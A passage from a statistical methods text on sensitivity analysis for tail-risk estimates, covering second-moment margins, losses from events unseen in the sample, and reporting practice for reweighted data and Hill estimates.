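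If nobody can justify a bound on the moment, an evaluator can calculate how large the moment could be before the conclusion fails. For non-negative losses, the one-sided bound with p = 2 has a margin of √(2m₂ log(1/δ)/n), where m₂ is the second moment. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin stays below 0.1 as long as m₂ is below about 17. If the sample second moment is 5, the margin is still below 0.1 when the true value is three times as large, but not when it is ten times as large.

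We can do the same for events missing from the sample. They may have a probability of up to 3/n, or 0.0003, so they can add 0.1 to the risk if their average loss is about 330. Engineers or domain experts who know how the system works may be able to tell whether it could ever incur such a loss, when this can't be determined from the sample.

For reweighted data, it is useful to report k̂ for the weighted loss, the number of draws, the k̂ threshold for that number of draws, and the average weight. A Hill estimate should be shown with the full Hill plot, and any average should be reported with the share contributed by its largest term. In the sample of fifteen losses, the largest loss contributes 65% of the average.
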